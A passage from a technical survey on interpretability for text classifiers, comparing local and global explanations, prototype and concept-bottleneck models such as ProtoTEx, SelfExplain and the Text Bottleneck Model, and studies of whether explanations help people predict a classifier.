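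Explanations by training example can be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering the whole model. A nearest-neighbour classifier returns different neighbours for each text, and Calderon and Reichart class its explanations as local. ProtoTEx compares every sentence with the same 20 prototypes and uses the same weights each time. Das and colleagues call this a global explanation because it links the model directly to learned clusters of training data. Ludan and colleagues nevertheless list ProtoTEx among the methods that find the training examples most similar to a particular input.

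Both descriptions are accurate. One refers to the examples shown, which change with each sentence, and the other to the set of prototypes, which stays the same. With two classes and 20 prototypes, the final layer has 40 weights, which show how a change in any sentence's distance to a prototype would affect its scores. Das and colleagues also sorted the validation sentences by type of propaganda and recorded the closest prototype to each. Different prototypes were closest to different types, which shows how the model behaves over a whole dataset.

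Ludan and colleagues' own classifier scores each text on a list of named concepts and combines the scores with fixed weights, which they count as a global explanation. ProtoTEx's weights should qualify by the same standard, so the first premise fails for prototype classifiers. The concepts add a name for each weight, whereas the user of a prototype classifier has to infer what each prototype stands for.

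### Three meanings of "global"

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "global", which researchers use for three different properties:

- **True of all inputs.** The explanation describes how the model behaves on every text, or on a stated share of texts. This is the property Ludan and colleagues want.
- **Drawn from the training set.** The explanation points to training data instead of words in the input.
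- **Shared by all predictions.** The explanation is a component that the model uses every time, such as a set of prototypes.

These meanings lead to conflicting classifications. Jourdan's doctoral thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues* (2024), classifies both influential training examples and prototypes as global explanations. Bhatt and colleagues also classify prototypical examples as global, but they treat identifying the training example that most affected a given prediction as local.

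A component can take part in every prediction without explaining the model. The final layer of an ordinary BERT classifier does this, because its weights apply to 768 numbers with no known meaning. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* notes that global methods often explain parts of a model rather than the whole. ProtoTEx fits that description, since people can follow its last step but not its encoder.

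SelfExplain shows most clearly that the three properties are separate. Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) present it in *SELFEXPLAIN* as the first self-explaining text classifier with both local and global explanations. It uses an ordinary encoder and final layer to choose the label, and adds two layers that work with phrases. A parser, a program that finds the grammatical structure of a sentence, identifies the phrases.

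The local layer gives each phrase in the input a relevance score:

relevance of phrase j = p(label | whole text) − p(label | text without phrase j)

The layer approximates the second probability by subtracting the whole text's vector from the phrase's vector and classifying the difference, without deleting the phrase and running the encoder again. A high score means the model would be much less confident without the phrase.

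The global layer compares the vector of the whole input with the vectors of all the phrases in the training data and returns the closest five or ten phrases. SelfExplain predicted a negative label for the film review "the iditarod lasts for days - this just felt like it did". The local layer picked out "for days", and the global layer returned "exploitation piece" and "heart attack".

During training, each of the two layers also has to predict the label, and the program adds their errors to the main one:

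L = L_label + αL_global + βL_local

Rajagopal and colleagues set α and β to 0.1 in their main results. The extra terms influence how the encoder learns, but the final layer computes the label only from the vector for the whole text, so removing both phrase layers after training would not change any label. Das and colleagues also criticize SelfExplain for not using the similar training phrases in the decision itself.

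SelfExplain's global explanations are global only in that they come from the training set. The layer retrieves a new list of phrases for each text, so the explanations do not apply to all inputs. For a review complaining of "the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative", it retrieved "empty theatres" and "tumble weed". The store of phrases is the same for every text, but the label does not depend on searching it.

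| What the user sees | True of all inputs | From the training set | Shared by all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale for one review | No | No | No |
| SelfExplain's retrieved phrases | No | Yes | No |
| ProtoTEx's prototypes and weights | Only for the step from distances to label | Yes, through the nearest examples | Yes |

Adding the two layers had little effect on accuracy. Rajagopal and colleagues tested two encoders on five datasets. When the global layer returned five phrases, accuracy rose slightly in nine of the ten comparisons and fell by 0.2 points in the other, on sorting questions by type. On film-review sentences, it rose from 93.4 to 94.6 percent with one encoder and from 94.8 to 95.1 percent with the other. The evidence that the retrieved phrases explain the label is weaker. A new classifier that received only those phrases was right 93 percent of the time, compared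 with 90 percent for one that received the full sentences. Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that the phrases help clarify the input. The phrases may instead reflect SelfExplain's decision, because the search uses a vector that training has shaped to predict the label. Since SelfExplain is more accurate than the full-sentence classifier, its decisions could account for the higher score.

Three judges also predicted SelfExplain's labels better when they had its explanations, by 22 percent on average. The test used only 16 sentences, and the judges predicted the label of the sentence being explained, so a phrase such as "empty theatres" could have revealed the label. The test did not measure whether the judges could predict labels for other sentences.

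Ludan and colleagues also object that SelfExplain treats each phrase as a separate concept, so its explanations draw on hundreds of thousands of concepts. Even a complete list would be too long to give anyone an overview of the model.

### One explanation is a poor guide to the rest

One could reply to Ludan and colleagues that people can combine many local explanations. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with single instances and working up to groups, and Calderon and Reichart agree that local evidence can gradually reveal general tendencies. If this is right, Ludan and colleagues' unstated premise is false.

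People often generalise from very few explanations. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) tested what happens when they do in *ExSum*. Their classifier, a version of RoBERTa, labelled film-review sentences as positive or negative. SHAP, a post-hoc method based on Shapley values, scored each word's contribution to the label. In one positive sentence, "memorable" scored highest, at 0.48, and "for" scored −0.02. A reader might conclude that the model relies on strongly positive words and ignores function words such as "for" and "the".

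Zhou and colleagues turned such conclusions into rules that a program can check. One rule was that every word more positive than "memorable", according to ratings in the dataset, has a score between 0.48 and 1. They measured three properties:

- **Coverage** is the share of words to which the rule applies, here 1.6 percent.
- **Validity** is the share of those words whose scores fall in the predicted range, here 3.1 percent.
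- **Sharpness** is the probability that a random word's score falls outside the range, here 99.8 percent.

The rule was precise but almost always wrong. Extending the range down to −0.01 raised validity to 90.4 percent, but sharpness fell to 28.6 percent. About 71 percent of all words fell within the wider range, so the prediction barely distinguished positive words from others. The conclusion about function words held more often than the original rule but was still unreliable. Only 64 percent of them had scores between −0.05 and 0.05, so more than a third had a noticeable effect.

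These figures are evidence against generalising from one explanation, but not against combining many. Zhou and colleagues use many explanations to write better rules, then combine the rules into a broader description of the model. They wrote and adjusted their rules for this classifier using 300 sentences, then tested them on another 1,910. Testing on separate sentences matters because a developer can always find a rule that fits the explanations already inspected.

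The same method could work for rationales. A developer might propose that the selector keeps every complaint about waiting, then measure how often it does so in new reviews. This would produce a claim about the selector's overall behavior with a known error rate, even though each rationale explains only one prediction.

### How many explanations are enough?

Suppose a classifier uses a shortcut, such as the name of a hospital, on a share p of its inputs. If a developer reads n explanations chosen at random, the probability that at least one involves the shortcut is

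1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a shortcut affects 0.5 percent of inputs, a developer who reads 100 explanations has only a 39 percent chance of seeing it. The developer would need to read about 598 for a 95 percent chance. Zhou and colleagues consider 30 explanations already cumbersome to inspect by hand, and reading 30 would give a 14 percent chance. If the classifier handled a million texts a day, the shortcut would affect 5,000 of them.

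A random sample of explanations can miss rare shortcuts. If a developer checks 100 randomly chosen explanations and finds no shortcut, they can be 95 percent confident only that any particular shortcut affects less than about 3 percent of inputs.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if the sample resembles the texts the classifier will receive, the explanation reveals the shortcut whenever the model uses it, and the reader notices it the first time. One hospital name among 598 rationales could easily look like an accident. The developer would need about 1,260 explanations for a 95 percent chance of seeing the shortcut at least three times. If the explanations revealed the shortcut in only half the cases where the model used it, the developer would need about 1,200 for the same chance of seeing it at least once.

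A targeted sample can be much smaller. Suppose the shortcut occurs only in texts that mention a hospital, and these make up 2 percent of all texts. The model then uses the shortcut in a quarter of them, and 11 explanations from that group give a 95 percent chance that at least one shows it. But the developer has to suspect in advance that hospital names affect the predictions. Reading explanations only for wrong predictions can miss a shortcut, because shortcuts often give the right label on data like the training set.

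### Ways of pooling, and what they lose

A program can process far more explanations than a person can read. For rationales, the simplest method is to count the selected words. Suppose the selector keeps "minutes" in 300 of the 400 restaurant reviews that contain it, and "noodles" in 25 of 500. The rates of 75 and 5 percent are more informative than the raw counts, because common words would dominate a list ranked by count. The developer can also calculate a separate rate for each predicted label, which partly answers Jourdan and colleagues' objection about whole classes.

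Counting how often each word is selected discards its context. A list headed by "disappointed" does not show whether the selector also kept a "not" before it. Averaging importance scores also loses context. If "cheap" adds 0.3 to the score for a favourable label in half the reviews and subtracts 0.3 in the other half, its average is zero, even though it changes the score in every review.

Bhatt and colleagues describe two organisations that reached opposite conclusions about averaging explanations of single predictions. One explained credit decisions with Shapley values and planned to average them for each predicted class, to show risk analysts what mattered most when the model refused loans. The other detected drivers' facial expressions in video and used heatmaps, which mark the most important parts of an image. It found no useful way to combine them across 100 million frames. Every loan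 application lists age in the same place, but a given pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next. Text is closer to video, because the tenth word of one review is unrelated to the tenth word of another. A program that combines explanations of text therefore has to match words or meanings instead of positions.

When explanations consist of training examples, a developer can count how often each example appears. An insurer in the same study wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. Many of the most influential customers were outliers who affected the predictions for every driver. The explanations were therefore useless to individual drivers, but they did reveal something about the model as a whole.

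Clustering can group passages that use different words for the same thing. Jourdan and colleagues' COCKATIEL does this for a whole class, though it is a post-hoc method that groups the classifier's internal vectors instead of its explanations. It collects texts or sentences from the inputs to which the model gave a particular label, and arranges their vectors in a table A. It then looks for two smaller tables with no negative numbers such that

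A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W represents a concept, and U records how strongly each passage expresses it. To find which concepts are important, the program randomly varies their strengths, rebuilds the vectors and passes them to the rest of the classifier. A concept is important if varying its strength changes the output a lot. Finally, the program removes words from a passage to find which ones express the concept.

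The result describes a class instead of a single text, but it depends on the developer's choices. Jourdan and colleagues found that passage length strongly affects the kind of explanation they get. Very short passages may be too vague to interpret, and long ones may mix several concepts. A person also has to decide what each cluster means. The organisation with the driving videos considered clustering its heatmaps, but people would have had to label those clusters too. Written justifications could also be clustered, but similar sentences might reflect a habit of phrasing rather than a common cause.

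A developer can also choose a small, representative set of explanations instead of combining them. Submodular pick, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced with LIME in 2016, selects examples whose explanations cover many important words with little repetition. Zhou and colleagues compare it with random choice for samples of 1, 10 and 30. Submodular pick should show the reader fewer near-identical cases, but it favors words that matter across the dataset, so it may still miss a shortcut that the model uses on 0.5 percent of inputs.

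None of these methods can recover information that the individual explanations leave out. In Jacovi and Goldberg's "Iran" example, the selector reacts to the country's name but passes on only "disappointed". In a word count over a million such rationales, "disappointed" would rank near the top and "Iran" would not appear. Pooling explanations reduces random errors, but it makes a consistent error look like a well-supported finding.

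Zhou and colleagues' measures have the same limit. A rule with high validity correctly predicts SHAP scores, but it describes the classifier only if those scores are faithful. A developer therefore has to test claims drawn from pooled explanations on the model itself. If the counts suggest that complaints about waiting lead to unfavourable labels, the developer can add such complaints to favourable reviews and measure how often the label changes. This test gives a global result that doesn't rely on the explanations.

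Pooling many faithful explanations can support general claims about a model's common behaviour if someone tests those claims on new texts. Pooling is much less reliable for rare behaviour, and it does not produce a complete set of principles.

### Who needs a local explanation, and who needs a global one?

The owner of the noodle restaurant, who wants to dispute one label, needs to know what affected it. Calderon and Reichart similarly argue that customers and physicians need local explanations because they are concerned with one decision or one patient. They expect scientists and business managers to prefer global explanations, which reveal broader patterns.

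Their survey partly supports this. Local explanations are used in 66.5 percent of healthcare papers that apply language-processing methods, compared with 25 percent of such papers in neuroscience. They also expect social scientists to prefer global explanations, but local ones make up 57.7 percent in that field. Convenience may be one reason, since they find that researchers outside language processing often choose familiar methods with easy-to-use software, such as LIME and SHAP.

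A global explanation can replace a local one only if it is complete. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* states that people who can interpret a whole model can also explain any single prediction. This holds for a small decision tree, where anyone can follow the path for a particular case, but not for an explanation that only reports averages. A loan applicant who learns that age mattered most for rejected applicants on average still does not know whether it affected their own application.

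A single decision can also raise a question about the classifier's overall behavior. If the restaurant owner suspects that the classifier treats reviews of foreign restaurants more harshly, even a perfect rationale for one review cannot show whether this is true. The owner would need evidence from many reviews, including reviews of competitors.

An auditor starts by asking how the model behaves overall. Bhatt and colleagues report that financial institutions must review every model internally before they use it, and want to check whether small changes to the inputs cause unexpectedly large changes in the outputs. Yet the researchers found that engineers and data scientists mostly used local explanations, which cover single predictions, to audit whole models before deployment, and seldom showed them to the people affected. Local explanations can reveal common faults, but a few dozen will usually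 miss a fault that affects one input in 200.

Some audits do not need explanations. Calderon and Reichart point out that a regulator may only have to confirm that a model performs equally well for two groups of people, which requires labelled test cases from both groups. If the error rates differ, explanations can help identify which words or topics to vary in the next test.

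## Classifiers that decide through a short list of named concepts

A concept bottleneck scores each text on a short list of named concepts, such as food quality or menu variety, and computes the label from those scores alone. Because every label comes from the same few concepts, an auditor could learn a lot about the classifier before testing it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the design for images in 2020, with experts choosing the concepts. In 2023, Ludan and colleagues adapted it to text and had a language model, GPT-4, choose the concepts instead. They offered their Text Bottleneck Model as an alternative to explanations that cover only one prediction at a time.

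### How the Text Bottleneck Model finds its concepts

The program starts with an empty list and runs for 30 rounds, so it can never have more than 30 concepts. Each round has five steps:

1. For every training text, find the ten texts with the most similar concept scores and average their prediction errors. Select the 20 texts with the highest averages.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts and their labels, with a description of the task and the current list, and ask for a new concept that separates the labels.
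3. Ask GPT-4 to repair any faults in the concept, such as an ambiguous question.
4. Have GPT-4 score the training texts on the new concept, and retrain the layer that predicts the label.
5. Keep the concept only if predictions on a random 100 training texts improve by more than a set amount.

Ludan and colleagues illustrate this with two restaurant reviews. The three-star review reads "Great food and ambiance, but quite limited choices on the menu", and the five-star review reads "Food, atmosphere, variety of choices… everything was excellent!" If the list contains only food quality and atmosphere, both reviews score +1 on each concept, and the model has to predict the same rating for both. If the list also includes "menu variety", the model can give the two reviews different ratings.

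Each concept comes with a question, possible answers, a guide to choosing between them and a number for each answer. To score menu variety, GPT-4 quotes the relevant snippets, reasons about them and picks an answer. "Wide variety" counts as +1, "low variety" as −1, and "uncertain" or "not applicable" as 0. The program also records a 0 if it cannot parse GPT-4's answer, so a 0 does not always mean that the review didn't mention the menu.

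### Adding up the scores

For star ratings, the last layer is a linear regression:

predicted rating = b + Σ w_k s_k

Here s_k is the text's score on concept k, w_k is that concept's learned weight and b is a constant. When the output is a category, the layer learns a separate weight for each pair of concept and label. The table uses invented weights and a constant of 3.0.

| Concept | Weight | Limited menu | Everything excellent | Noodle review |
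|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food quality | 0.9 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Atmosphere | 0.3 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Menu variety | 0.5 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Service | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Predicted stars** | | **3.7** | **4.7** | **2.7** |

The predicted rating for the review that mentions a limited menu is 3.0 + 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 3.7 stars. Without the menu variety concept, the same weights would give each of the first two reviews 4.2 stars.

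The weights are the global explanation. In any review, changing the service score from −1 to +1 raises the predicted rating by 2.4 stars. But a weight does not show how often its concept appears, so an auditor also needs to know how many reviews have a nonzero score for that concept.

The scores and snippets are the local explanation. For the noodle review, the food adds 0.9 stars and the service takes away 1.2, with "waited fifty minutes" as the supporting snippet. The restaurant's owner could argue that a wait for a table is not part of the service. If the service score changed to 0, the prediction would rise to 3.9 stars.

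The step from text to score remains opaque. GPT-4 reads the whole review, and the weights do not show whether a wait of twenty minutes would also have scored −1. The snippets do not show this either, because GPT-4 may have based its answer on other words, and the last layer receives only the number. Wang, Xu and Yang (2026) object in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* that such a model replaces one classification with several smaller ones, each as opaque as the original. The global explanation therefore covers only the last step, as in ProtoTEx, although here people can use the definitions to check the scores against the text.

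### The 2023 results

Ludan and colleagues used twelve datasets, most with 250 texts for training and 250 for testing. On three sentiment classification tasks, the model's accuracy averaged 89.6 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. With test sets this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. On six other classification tasks, the model averaged 74.5 percent and the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 averaged 82.3 percent.

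Comparing the bottleneck with GPT-4 itself is a fairer way to measure how the bottleneck affects performance, since GPT-4 does the scoring. With up to ten examples in its prompt, GPT-4 averaged 84.0 percent on the sentiment tasks and 76.5 percent on the others. The bottleneck did better on sentiment almost entirely because of lines of poetry, where it scored 80.0 percent and GPT-4 scored 62.8 percent.

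The concept-based classifier trailed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 by the most on fake news, scoring 75.5 versus 95.0 percent. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment breaks down into independent parts, whereas the truth of a news claim may depend on when someone made it. A sum of separate scores cannot represent that dependence.

In natural language inference, the list included "hypothesis truthfulness", which concerns only one of the two sentences. Relying on one sentence is a known shortcut in that dataset. A developer could notice it by reading a list of at most 30 concepts instead of hundreds of explanations of individual predictions. This works only if the shortcut is one of the concepts, because a shortcut that GPT-4 uses when it scores a text would not appear in the list.

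Three of the researchers also judged the concepts for six datasets. They found that about 25 percent were redundant and about 15 percent leaked the label, meaning that scoring the concept amounted to doing the original task. Redundant concepts, like redundant prototypes, make the weights misleading. If the program split service into "service quality" and "staff attentiveness", with a weight of 0.6 each, food quality would have the largest single weight at 0.9, although service would still matter more, with a total of 1.2.

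To check the scores, students answered the same concept questions as GPT-4. The median correlation between their scores was 0.81 for restaurant reviews but 0.32 for fake news. For the fake-news concept "fact checking", GPT-4 answered that texts could be fact-checked, although it had no access to outside sources. Readers who see a concept's name may therefore believe the classifier made a check that it never made.

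### When a concept restates the label

Ludan and colleagues trained five models on the same restaurant data. The two most accurate both contained leaking concepts, such as "overall restaurant quality" and "dining experience". If such a concept has the largest weight, the global explanation is circular, because the concept restates the rating it is supposed to explain. The sum is correct, but GPT-4 in effect decided the rating when it scored the concept. The procedure encourages such concepts because it keeps whatever improves predictions.

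Wang and colleagues looked for the same fault on ten tasks, using a newer and smaller model, GPT-4o mini, for the scoring. On four tasks, at least one concept had a correlation above 0.60 with the label. The model identified sports news from two concepts with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each label) of 98.0 percent. The concept "mention of athlete or sports team" alone reached 97.2 percent.

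Correlation with the label is an imperfect test for leakage. It can flag legitimate concepts, such as mentioning a team when the label is sports news, because any good reason for a label correlates with it. It can also miss a concept that restates the label if the model scores that concept inaccurately. The six concepts for detecting sarcasm included "mock sincerity" and "subtle irony". None of the six exceeded the correlation threshold, yet people gave four of them the worst possible rating for leakage. Checking for leakage therefore requires reading the definitions as well as computing the correlations.

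### When a concept is missing

An incomplete list can also mislead, because the regression may give weight to a concept that has no effect on the ratings. Suppose a restaurant's ratings depend only on service, going up one star when it is good and down one star when it is bad. The list contains atmosphere but not service, and the two would receive the same score in 80 percent of reviews. If good and bad scores are equally common, the regression gives atmosphere a weight of 0.6.

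That weight describes the classifier correctly, since the classifier does use atmosphere to predict the rating. But a manager who took the weight as a finding about customers would redecorate when the restaurant needed more waiters. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, likewise warn that a list that omits important concepts can mislead users about which concepts matter.

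Missing concepts can also lead to a second kind of leakage, in which a score carries information that its definition excludes. This is a particular risk when scores can take any value and the model learns to score concepts and predict labels at the same time. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person would score "grey breast" as 0 for a photographed bird without one, but a model might give 0.2 because the bird's head is grey. The last layer can use that 0.2 to help identify the species. Likewise, an "atmosphere" score could reflect complaints about waiters. The weights would then no longer show how much each named concept affects the classifier's predictions.

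*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) contrasts ordinary training, which requires each internal number to predict its concept, with a stricter design that requires the concept to predict the number. Ordinary training doesn't stop the number from carrying other information. In the stricter design, if the concept determines the number completely, the number can't carry any other information.

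### Scoring by similarity

The largest dataset in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) has 560,000 texts and 476 concepts, so scoring every text on every concept with a large language model could take about 267 million calls. The paper's design, CB-LLM, avoids almost all of these calls by using a sentence encoder for the scoring. ChatGPT lists typical concepts for each label, and the encoder turns every concept and every text into a vector. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is high when the text and the concept have similar meanings. A classifier built on RoBERTa then learns to reproduce these scores, and a linear layer with few non-zero weights predicts the label from them.

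Scoring the largest datasets took about 1.6 hours, whereas a language model with 8 billion parameters needed 8.8 hours to score 1,000 texts. CB-LLM's accuracy was within 0.6 points of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa's on four datasets, and slightly higher on two of them. On film-review sentences, CB-LLM scored 94.1 percent and RoBERTa 94.6 percent.

About 3.5 points of CB-LLM's average accuracy come from a correction that Sun and colleagues apply before training. It sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT listed the concept under a different label from the text's true one. The noodle review is unfavourable, so its score for "amazing flavors" would become zero, although the reviewer called the noodles superb. The correction removes some errors, but by design it also leaks the label into the scores that the classifier learns to reproduce. "Amazing flavors" comes to mean something closer to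 "amazing flavors in a favourable review".

Sun and colleagues' own experiment with restaurant and business reviews fits this concern. When they removed the concept "overpriced", the classifications of 2,726 test reviews changed from unfavourable to favourable. A separate language model found a complaint about prices in 79 percent of these reviews. In the rest, either that model missed the complaint or "overpriced" had responded to something else. Even so, the experiment shows that named concepts have a practical benefit, since a developer who considers one unfair can switch it off for every text at once.

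CB-LLM's lists had 208 to 476 concepts, too many for anyone to take in. People found that the highest-scoring texts matched their concepts, but this does not rule out leakage, because those texts may fit both the concept and its label.

### How long should the list be?

In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) call a list of concepts complete if it is the smallest that covers the dataset and nearly matches the original classifier's accuracy. Their method, CT-CBM, uses a small language model to list the topics of each text and groups similar topics into candidate concepts. It then ranks the candidates by how important they are to the original classifier and how easily a simple rule can detect them in that classifier's vectors.

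The program then adds concepts in stages. At each stage it trains the bottleneck with and without a residual layer, an extra connection that passes on information the concepts miss. The program stops when the version without the residual layer reaches 95 percent of the other version's accuracy, and it then discards the residual layer. PRISM, by contrast, keeps its residual layer in the finished model.

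The table compares CT-CBM with Bhan and colleagues' version of CB-LLM, both built on BERT. Concept F1 measures how well each model detects its own concepts, using a language model's annotations as the reference labels.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary BERT | Accuracy, CT-CBM | Concepts, CB-LLM | Concepts, CT-CBM | Concept F1, CB-LLM | Concept F1, CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 91.0% | 90.6% | 41 | 12 | 56.0% | 74.5% |
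| Encyclopedia entries | 99.4% | 99.5% | 63 | 18 | 56.0% | 92.9% |
| Contract clauses | 95.6% | 96.1% | 78 | 13 | 47.7% | 80.2% |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 57 | 15 | 29.2% | 62.3% |
| Film genres | 91.7% | 92.7% | 68 | 14 | 29.8% | 84.5% |

CT-CBM needed far fewer concepts for similar accuracy, except on medical abstracts, where it lost six points. The stopping rule did not prevent this loss because it compares the bottleneck with its own residual version, not with the original classifier. CT-CBM has an advantage in the concept scores because it selects concepts partly for being easy to detect, while CB-LLM has to detect the whole list. Bhan and colleagues also had to convert CB-LLM's numerical scores into yes-or-no answers.

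These results use concept annotations from an earlier method that needs more resources. With CT-CBM's own annotations, concept F1 fell to 52.1 percent on news topics and 50.4 percent on film genres, so the concepts CT-CBM found with fewer resources were harder to detect.

Matching the residual version's accuracy is also weak evidence that a concept list is complete. CT-CBM learns to detect concepts and predict labels at the same time, which Feng and colleagues consider the arrangement most prone to leakage. A short list whose concept scores carry extra information would also pass the stopping rule. Low concept F1 is a warning sign of this leakage.

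*AnyBottle* (2026) lets the number of concepts vary with the text. It builds a list by repeatedly adding the concept that best explains where the concept-based classifier still disagrees with an ordinary one. It then trains the concept-based classifier to work with any number of concepts from the start of the list, so an easy text may need only a few concepts and a hard text may need more.

### Replacing concepts that turn out badly

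The Text Bottleneck Model never revises an accepted concept, and it gives GPT-4 only a handful of misclassified texts in each round. Feng and colleagues' BC-LLM keeps the number of concepts fixed, often at about five, and repeatedly tries to replace one of them. It drops a concept and uses half of the training data to find phrases that help predict the label beyond what the remaining concepts explain. A language model turns these phrases into candidate yes-or-no questions and answers them for every text.

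The other half of the data determines whether a candidate enters the list. In the simplest version, the probability of accepting it is

min(1, p(held-out labels | new list) / p(held-out labels | old list))

The search always accepts a candidate concept that makes the held-out labels more probable. It also accepts one that makes them half as probable half the time, which helps it move away from a mediocre list. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, the search settles on the most predictive concepts as the data grow, even if the language model makes poor suggestions. Leakage is still possible, because a concept that restates the label would be highly predictive.

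One test of BC-LLM used labels generated from five facts in patients' notes, such as whether the patient smoked or was retired. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given the true concepts. Another test, on real data, added four concepts from clinical notes to a hospital's model for predicting which heart-failure patients would return. AUC, the probability that a patient who returned gets a higher risk score than one who did not, rose from 0.60 to 0.64. With only 500 test patients, the 95 percent range for the new model was 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement is uncertain. Clinicians also rated BC-LLM's concepts as more relevant than those of the other models.

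BC-LLM returns many lists of concepts and averages their predictions. "History of drug use" appeared in 76 percent of the lists for heart-failure patients and "hypertension" in 47 percent. Users can see from these shares that another list might have worked equally well, which a single set of weights would not show. The drawback is that the global explanation is a collection of models instead of one short formula.

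### Learning from ten examples

With only a few labelled texts, there may not be enough data to learn reliable weights. In *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026) do without them and predict from the similarity between a text and each concept. Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, describes the mechanism. A language model writes concepts typical of each label, plus others that distinguish one label from another. The program shortlists the labels whose typical concepts are most similar to the text, then compares the shortlisted labels in pairs. The final score for label i is

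s_i = αp_i + (1 − α)d_i

where p_i is the text's average similarity to the label's closest typical concepts, and d_i measures how well the label does in the pairwise comparisons. The language model rewrites concepts that led to errors on the training examples, but the finished classifier does not need it.

In tests with ten examples, the method was 85.5 percent accurate on news topics and 83.9 percent on film-review sentences. The best earlier bottleneck classifiers scored 68.3 and 63.3 percent. DeepSeek, a large language model given the same number of examples in its prompt, scored 79.0 and 96.3 percent. The method therefore does best where labels differ by topic.

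Every concept belongs to a known label and the formula is the same for every text, so one explanation of the last step covers all texts. But the concepts work much like prototypes with written descriptions, and as with prototypes, the similarity scores do not show what a text and a concept have in common.

### Can two people apply the concept?

A definition is of little use to an auditor if two people who apply it to the same text reach different scores. Wang and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

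κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80 percent of texts and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.6. For concepts from the Text Bottleneck Model, average kappa between people was 0.27 on sarcasm and 0.45 on science and technology news. A better language model would not fix this, because the people disagreed about what the concepts' definitions meant.

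Wang and colleagues' alternative, LFD, shows a language model pairs of similar texts with different labels and asks what distinguishes them. Some resulting features are word patterns that a program can check, such as whether a story contains a final score. Others require reading comprehension. LFD keeps a feature only if two language models from different companies agree on where it applies, with a kappa of at least 0.70, and if adding it improves the predictions made from the features already chosen.

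Average balanced accuracy over the ten tasks was 70.8 percent for LFD and 70.7 percent for the Text Bottleneck Model. Average kappa between people rose to 0.69 on sarcasm and 0.68 on science news. Much of this gain seems to come from the word patterns, which are easy to apply. On science news, average kappa between people was only 0.39 for the five reading-comprehension features with enough human ratings, although the language models agreed on them at 0.75. Two language models can evidently share an interpretation that people do not. The method in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on language models to judge whether people could understand a concept, so it may have the same weakness.

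LFD's lists were also longer than the Text Bottleneck Model's, with a median of 21.5 features compared with 6, and building one for 1,000 texts cost $5 to $15 instead of $1 to $2. On sarcasm, LFD's balanced accuracy was 57.5 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the Text Bottleneck Model, whose concepts mostly restated the label. Both models scored about 60 percent at spotting fake hotel reviews, while a simple classifier that used each text's vector, whose dimensions have no names, scored 87 percent, so the vector contained strong evidence of deception that neither model's concepts captured.

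## Choosing between the kinds

Researchers have rarely tested several kinds of explanation on the same task, and even more rarely with people. Some studies test whether an explanation helps people do the classifier's job, such as spotting a fake review. Others test whether it helps people understand the classifier, usually by asking them to predict its output. Success on the first kind of test is weak evidence of understanding, because someone who accepts a good classifier's labels will be right more often without learning anything about how it works.

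### Can people predict the classifier?

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports an early comparison with 32 undergraduates. In one test, the students studied 16 inputs with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the other test, they predicted the model's output on an altered input, before and after seeing an explanation of its original prediction. The model was wrong on half the inputs, so students could not do well just by working out the true label.

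Three of the methods were post hoc. LIME scored words, Anchor listed a few words whose presence almost guaranteed the prediction, and a third method edited the text step by step until the label flipped. The fourth method was a prototype classifier, which gives a text the label of its nearest prototype and shows which words made the two similar. Some students saw all four explanations together. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error. The last column combines film reviews with income records.

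| Explanation | Film reviews, both tests | Altered inputs, both datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Step-by-step edits | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| All four | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

None of the methods clearly helped on film reviews. The gain from prototypes on altered inputs is statistically significant, but Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance. On new inputs, accuracy was 2.6 points lower with prototypes, which is within the margin of error.

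One of their examples shows why a prototype may not help. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and students had to predict whether several word changes would flip the label. The nearest prototype praised a first-time director for working around a screenplay's "sappier elements", and the explanation marked no words as important. The label flipped, but the prototype gave no sign that it would.

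Das and colleagues asked online workers to guess whether ProtoTEx had labelled a sentence as propaganda. The workers were right 50 percent of the time when they saw the training examples behind the decision, and 43.3 percent when they saw random examples. They could also say they had no idea, and did so in 8 percent of cases with the real examples and 23.3 percent with the random ones. When they did guess, they were right about 54 percent of the time with the real examples and 56 percent with the random ones. The real examples therefore made people more willing to guess, but did not make their guesses more accurate.

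Zheng and colleagues' guessing game gave a similarly weak result for rationales. Written justifications did better in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but that study's observers were language models.

### Do people make better decisions?

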